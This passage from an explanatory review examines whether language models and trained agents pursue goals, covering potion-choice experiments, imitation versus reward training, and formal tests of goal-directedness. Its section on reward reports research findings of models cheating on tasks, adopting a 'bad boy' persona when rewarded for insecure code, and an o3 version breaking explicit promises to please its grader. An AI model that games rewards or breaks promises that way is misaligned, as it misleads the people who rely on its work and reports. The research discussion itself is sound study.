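| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept making it, which is why they did so well while learning and so badly in the test. Claude was just as repetitive but rarely found a recipe, and the potion it made most often was always the first on the list. People tried different potions, gradually learned the recipes and often practised them in cycles. Gemini came closest to this and learned almost every recipe, but its performance varied much less across runs than people's did.

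Telling GPT-5 and Gemini that they were university students taking part in the experiment did little to make their choices more like people's. With this instruction, GPT-5's entropy was 0.08. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen3's entropy to 0.73 but left GPT-5's at 0.04. These are 2025 models, but the researchers reached the same conclusions when the newer GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version that people had used.

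A model can therefore write convincingly as a person and still choose goals differently from one. Centaur is the best evidence that imitation can produce this difference, because its extra training was meant to make it match people in experiments. It spread its choices almost as widely as people did, but it switched potions more often and learned far less. It seems to have copied some of the variety in people's behaviour without the learning that this variety helped them do.

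GPT-5 may have kept choosing the same potion because each new prompt included the record of its earlier choices, and a text predictor may continue a repeated pattern. GPT-5 may also have learned from reward to stay with whatever works. This behavior could easily look like a strong desire for that potion.

### What reward adds

Developers train commercial assistants by reward as well as imitation, so the assistants' behaviour can't be credited to imitation alone. This applies to the Claude model that planned its rhymes, and even more to agents that spend hours on a programming task. Rewarding agents for finishing tasks strengthens persistence, whether or not anyone in the training text was persistent, so an agent that works around one obstacle after another may not be copying a determined person.

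Imitation and reward can combine. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code and bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona. The model received only a numerical reward and had no example answers to copy, so the character probably came from text it had learned earlier, and the reward made that character more likely to appear.

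Zhao and colleagues found that developers can sometimes train a model with rewards without teaching it to cheat. They rewarded a model on tasks where it could cheat, and penalized it for moving away from a reference character. Cheating fell from between 42% and 55%, depending on the instruction, to at most 0.2%, and the model still became more accurate.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reward training could make their account less useful. Networks that start with no knowledge of human text can learn superhuman chess from reward alone, so a system can pursue a result skillfully without imitating a character. But Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

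*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that reward can change what a model responds to. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after learning from synthetic documents that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

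## When such behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot rolls forward a little way, sweeps the camera round, fires at any part of the picture that is blue enough, and rolls on. Alexander argues that it doesn't want anything, though someone watching would probably say that it wants to rid the world of blue things.

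Scott Alexander describes a robot programmed to fire a laser at whatever looks blue to its camera. Suppose someone puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue, but the robot fires through the hologram instead, and does so again every time it comes back. Then someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so yellow objects look blue. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow objects. Adding a human-level intelligence in a side module wouldn't change this, because the program that fires the laser doesn't use its output. Alexander concludes that the robot only executes a rule. Its builders may have had a goal, such as destroying cancer cells marked with blue dye, but the rule they wrote doesn't contain that goal.

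Stuart Armstrong replied in 2021 with *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*. He thinks that if engineers had rewarded the robot for blasting blue objects, instead of writing the rule themselves, it would seem to be a blue-minimiser after all, just not a very well designed one. A better-designed robot would detect that blue is an imperfect sign of cancer, since some healthy cells are blue and some cancerous ones aren't. It would then become cautious and ask its programmers what they wanted. Armstrong adds that engineers would have to build this behaviour in, because ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce it.

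Most of the systems in earlier sections are closer to Armstrong's robot than to Alexander's. Engineers trained them, so nobody can simply read the rule they follow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that there is no established method for deciding whether such a system has a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria, which sometimes give different answers about the same system.

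### Goals as useful predictions

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

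Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards". The strategy works on chess computers and clams, and to some extent on thermostats. Dennett also mentions an electrician who used it to protect a water pump, reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking the second-best.

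Treating the blue-minimising robot as pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour well until the hologram appears. Revising the goal to "shoot at whatever looks blue to the camera" only restates the program. Alexander compares such revisions to overfitting a curve. Similarly, saying that the wall-breaking robot wants to finish quickly is useful only if it predicts something new, such as which of two unfamiliar routes the robot will take.

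The hologram test can fail to detect a goal, though, when a robot has a false belief about the world. A reader of Alexander's post imagined a robot that chooses its actions for their effects, but models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and assumes that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. It behaves exactly like the original robot, wasting its shots on the hologram. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a related proof that gaps between a system's internal model and the real world strictly limit what observers can infer about its goals.

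### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device explanation describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent explanation describes it by what it is trying to achieve. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions})=\frac{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{actions}\mid\text{device})}$$

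Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules. The agents needn't be perfect, since the calculation allows for any rate of mistakes.

The researchers tried this on a triangle they steered around a grid containing four balloons. The device rules could depend only on what was in front of the triangle and on its last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. But when the triangle changed targets halfway, they favoured the agent explanation only if it allowed for changes of goal.

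Now suppose a robot passes a series of breakable walls, and at each one it either breaks through or goes round. On the agent explanation, it wants to finish quickly and takes the quicker option with some fixed but unknown probability. On the device explanation, it breaks walls with some fixed but unknown probability, whichever way is quicker. If every value of these probabilities is equally likely at the start, the formulas of Orseau and colleagues reduce to

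$$P(\text{actions}\mid\text{agent})=\frac{q!\,(n-q)!}{(n+1)!},\qquad P(\text{actions}\mid\text{device})=\frac{b!\,(n-b)!}{(n+1)!}$$

where n is the number of walls, q is how often the robot took the quicker option and b is how many walls it broke.

| What the robot did | Under agent | Under device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke five walls where breaking was quicker | 1/6 | 1/6 | 50% |
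| Then went round a sixth where going round was quicker | 1/7 | 1/42 | 86% |
| Or broke the sixth as well | 1/42 | 1/7 | 14% |

However determined the robot looks, we can't tell whether it is an agent here by watching it break five walls that are worth breaking, or even 50. We need to see what it does at a wall that isn't worth breaking. If the robot walks round it, the odds become six to one in favour of an agent, and if the robot breaks it, they become six to one against.

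The conclusion also depends on which devices the observer has thought of. Suppose the sixth wall had an open gap beside it and the other five didn't. The robot might be a device that breaks walls except where it sees a gap, with a separate unknown probability of breaking each kind of wall. This explanation gives the robot's actions a probability of 1/12, so the probability that the robot is an agent falls from 86% to 63%. The observer should next test the robot on a wall beside a gap that leads to a dead end. The probability that it is an agent rises to 82% if it breaks this wall and falls to 24% if it walks into the dead end.

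Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe their result as a subjective probability. They also accept that an agent in their sense may not reason at all. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without the program's search. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than millions of apparently arbitrary numbers. A chess network would count as an agent for the same reason, whether or not it had learned to look ahead.

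### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. They also point out that when a system chooses between only two actions, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that attributing a goal to it can't make the description much shorter. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

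They illustrate the test with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. Suppose the ice now becomes so slippery that the mouse moves as intended only a quarter of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should start trying to go left. A mouse with a habit of going right will keep trying to go right.

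The system has to be able to find out about the change. A person could learn of it by being told and the mouse through repeated trials, but a thermostat can't learn of it either way. If an engineer replaces its heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test.

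Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A process that trains a network by rewarding it will produce a different policy if the environment changes, so the process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts. This partly reconciles Alexander and Armstrong. The process that trains Armstrong's robot is directed at destroying blue objects, but the robot itself may be no more of an agent than Alexander's.

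This test may be too strict for the wall problem. A robot with a fixed network could still see that a wall is thin, compare two routes and take the shorter one. It would be choosing actions for their effects, at least the effects it learned about in training. It would fail only if an effect changed in a way it couldn't detect. Some fixed networks may even pass the test, since an engineer can tell a language model that a command now does something different.

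### A score for goal-directedness

Agency can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a policy π and a goal U, their score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi_{\beta}(D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

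where D is a decision, |D| is the number of options and π_β is how a system pursuing U with competence β would behave. Taking the best-fitting β means that a clumsy system can still score above zero.

For instance, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system whose actions can't affect the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour equally well.

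The score depends heavily on where one measures it. At a site where breaking every wall saves time, a robot that always breaks walls scores 0.69 per wall for the goal of finishing quickly. At another site, where breaking saves five steps at half of the walls and wastes five at the rest, the same robot with the same policy scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They suggest that a true goal might predict behaviour across such changes, while a spurious one predicts it only in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

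They also prove that if an agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent must look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. In CoinRun, while the coin stayed at the end of the level, getting it depended only on where the agent finished, so even an agent that cared only about the coin would have looked just as determined to reach that spot.

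Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective. They imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the mouse a score of zero, but zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so the score doesn't show that this mouse has no interest in cheese. It is also unclear which goal to test. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its movements may fit all three. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

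This is a good reason not to treat 0.69 as a fact about the robot alone. But engineers usually need to know which of a few descriptions will predict what a robot does at the next site, not whether it has a goal in general. They can often find out by building a test in which the descriptions predict different behaviour.

### Steering back past obstacles

In debates about AI risk, people also use "want" in a purely behavioural sense, where a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever new obstacles come up. Nobody can fully plan a large engineering project in advance, because unexpected problems keep coming up, so a system that finishes such projects must keep finding ways past them. On this view, getting better at long tasks is almost the same change as appearing to want things more.

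A critic might point to a chess program, which steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays but does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. One reply is that wanting in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of obstacles a system can deal with, and the chess program can deal only with those on the board.

Language models are also hard to classify. A good model will suggest ways round any obstacle to almost any goal that a user types, so one could say that it has all of those goals or none. The user can also change its goal by typing something else, whereas arguments about dangerous AI usually assume a goal that people can't change so easily. Whether there is a lasting goal may depend on what one counts as the system. The model alone may have none, but a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step towards a fixed goal, and carries out each answer,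 will steer back to that goal.

Under this definition, breaking one wall is weak evidence that the robot has the goal of finishing. The evidence would be much stronger if the robot met a locked gate, then a trench, then a wall too strong to break, and found a different way past each.

### What 108 maze agents preferred

Predicting which goal a system will seem to have after training would be useful under any definition of pursuing a goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies this in small mazes with randomly placed walls. Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object (a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue). An agent gained one point for reaching its object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object, which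 gave 108 agents including the originals.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 kinds of object and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent in 100 mazes per pair and recorded which object it reached first, if either. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so it could easily have behaved erratically.

Most of the agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted one score per object to three-quarters of the pairs. With these scores, they could predict the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This average also includes 190 other agents they had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

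Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. For example, an agent that had learned to reach red crosses tended to choose crosses over other red objects, but one that had learned to reach red diamonds was influenced more by colour. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

An agent first trained to reach blue diamonds still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds after retraining on red crosses. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents came to favour that feature more, and favoured the new feature less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent that moved from red diamonds to red crosses came to favour red more strongly, but never favoured crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on red crosses.

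Brown and Young developed a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each colour and shape a value, and an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. In a simplified version, where every feature starts at zero and learns at the same speed, each of the two features gains half of what the object lacks:

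$$\text{gain per feature}=\frac{\text{target}-\text{current value of the object}}{2}$$

Suppose the target is 4. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so training on red crosses adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 |

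The last agent should choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its most recent training focused on crosses. It already had a reason to approach red crosses, so it learned less about the shape from that training.

In the full model, some features are learned faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut comparisons. When Brown and Young left out the runs in which agents reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%. A version that used only the latest stage of training did considerably worse. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so order usually mattered much less than which objects an agent had ever trained on.

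After Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages far better than chance. However, they used only one kind of network, one training method and one kind of maze, and they trained each agent once. The strong effect of shape may be specific to the type of image-processing network they used.

### Do consistent choices amount to a goal?

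A system can behave consistently without pursuing a goal. A nail between two magnets will move to the stronger one, so if it moves to magnet A over B and to B over C, it will also move to A over C. One could give each magnet a score and predict where the nail will go every time, but the nail doesn't want anything. The blue-minimising robot would be just as consistent if it were programmed to fire at the bluest object first.

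Behaviour doesn't have to be consistent to count as pursuing a goal, either. Someone who sets out for the shops, remembers an appointment and turns back is pursuing a goal at each stage, although no fixed scores for the two places would explain both walks. The same was true of the changing triangle in Orseau and colleagues' experiment.

How the agents reached the cross may matter more than their scores. A nail moves straight towards a magnet and stops if something solid is in the way, but the maze agents got round walls in mazes they had never seen. "It goes to the cross" therefore predicts many movements from very little information, and Dennett would probably accept that the agents had a desire to reach it. However, the agents saw the whole maze at every step, so they may have learned which way to turn for a given pattern of walls and objects without comparing the results of different routes.

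The trained network would less readily count as pursuing a goal under Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose an engineer reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the agent right. The network would probably keep sending the old commands and run into walls, because it stopped learning when training ended. This would show that its steering depends on the commands having the same effects as in training. It wouldn't prove that the network had no goal, since it might have the goal of reaching the cross but be unable to work out the new controls.

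The leftover preferences are also hard to describe as a goal of the whole training process. The second stage rewarded agents for reaching red crosses. Their preference for blue diamonds survived because no blue diamonds appeared in that stage, so the preference had no effect on their reward.

These agents seem to have had preferences in a behavioural sense. The evidence that they pursued goals by means-end reasoning is much weaker, because the study measured which object an agent reached, not how it chose its route. The scores are enough to predict which object an agent will choose, but they are less useful for predicting what it will do when its usual route to that object is blocked.

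### New routes and missing cues

How engineers should deal with bad behaviour depends on whether it comes from a habit or from means-end reasoning. On the obstacle course, the open route takes 12 steps and going through the plasterboard takes seven. Suppose a third route, through a garden fence, takes eight. One robot breaks the plasterboard because it has a habit of pushing at thin panels, and another breaks it because it has compared the routes.

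If the engineers replace the plasterboard with steel, the first robot takes the open route, because nothing is left to trigger its habit. The second robot breaks through the fence instead, which takes one more step. The engineers could protect the fence too, but they would then have to think of every other shortcut before the robot found it. It would be better to change how the robot scores routes, for instance by penalising damage, since that also affects shortcuts nobody has thought of.

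The same repair, penalising damage when routes are scored, could fail on the habit because a robot acting from habit may never score its routes. Engineers would need to train it with thin panels that it should leave alone, or remove the panels. The robot arms did what people asked more often once the familiar object that served as the cue was off the table.

Habits can be the more dangerous kind of failure. A planner trying to finish a task will normally stop pushing at a wall once it learns that this doesn't help, whereas Alexander's robot will fire at a hologram until its batteries run out. But the damage from a habit is easier to anticipate, because it happens where the cue is. Engineers can search a site for thin panels more easily than they can list every route a capable planner might find.

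A single system can pursue a goal and also respond to things that don't help it reach that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every run. With the door removed but the key still there, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The model seems to have been pursuing the goal square while also responding to an object that usually matters in such puzzles. Removing the key would probably prevent those detours, but there is no reason to think it would stop the model from heading for the square.
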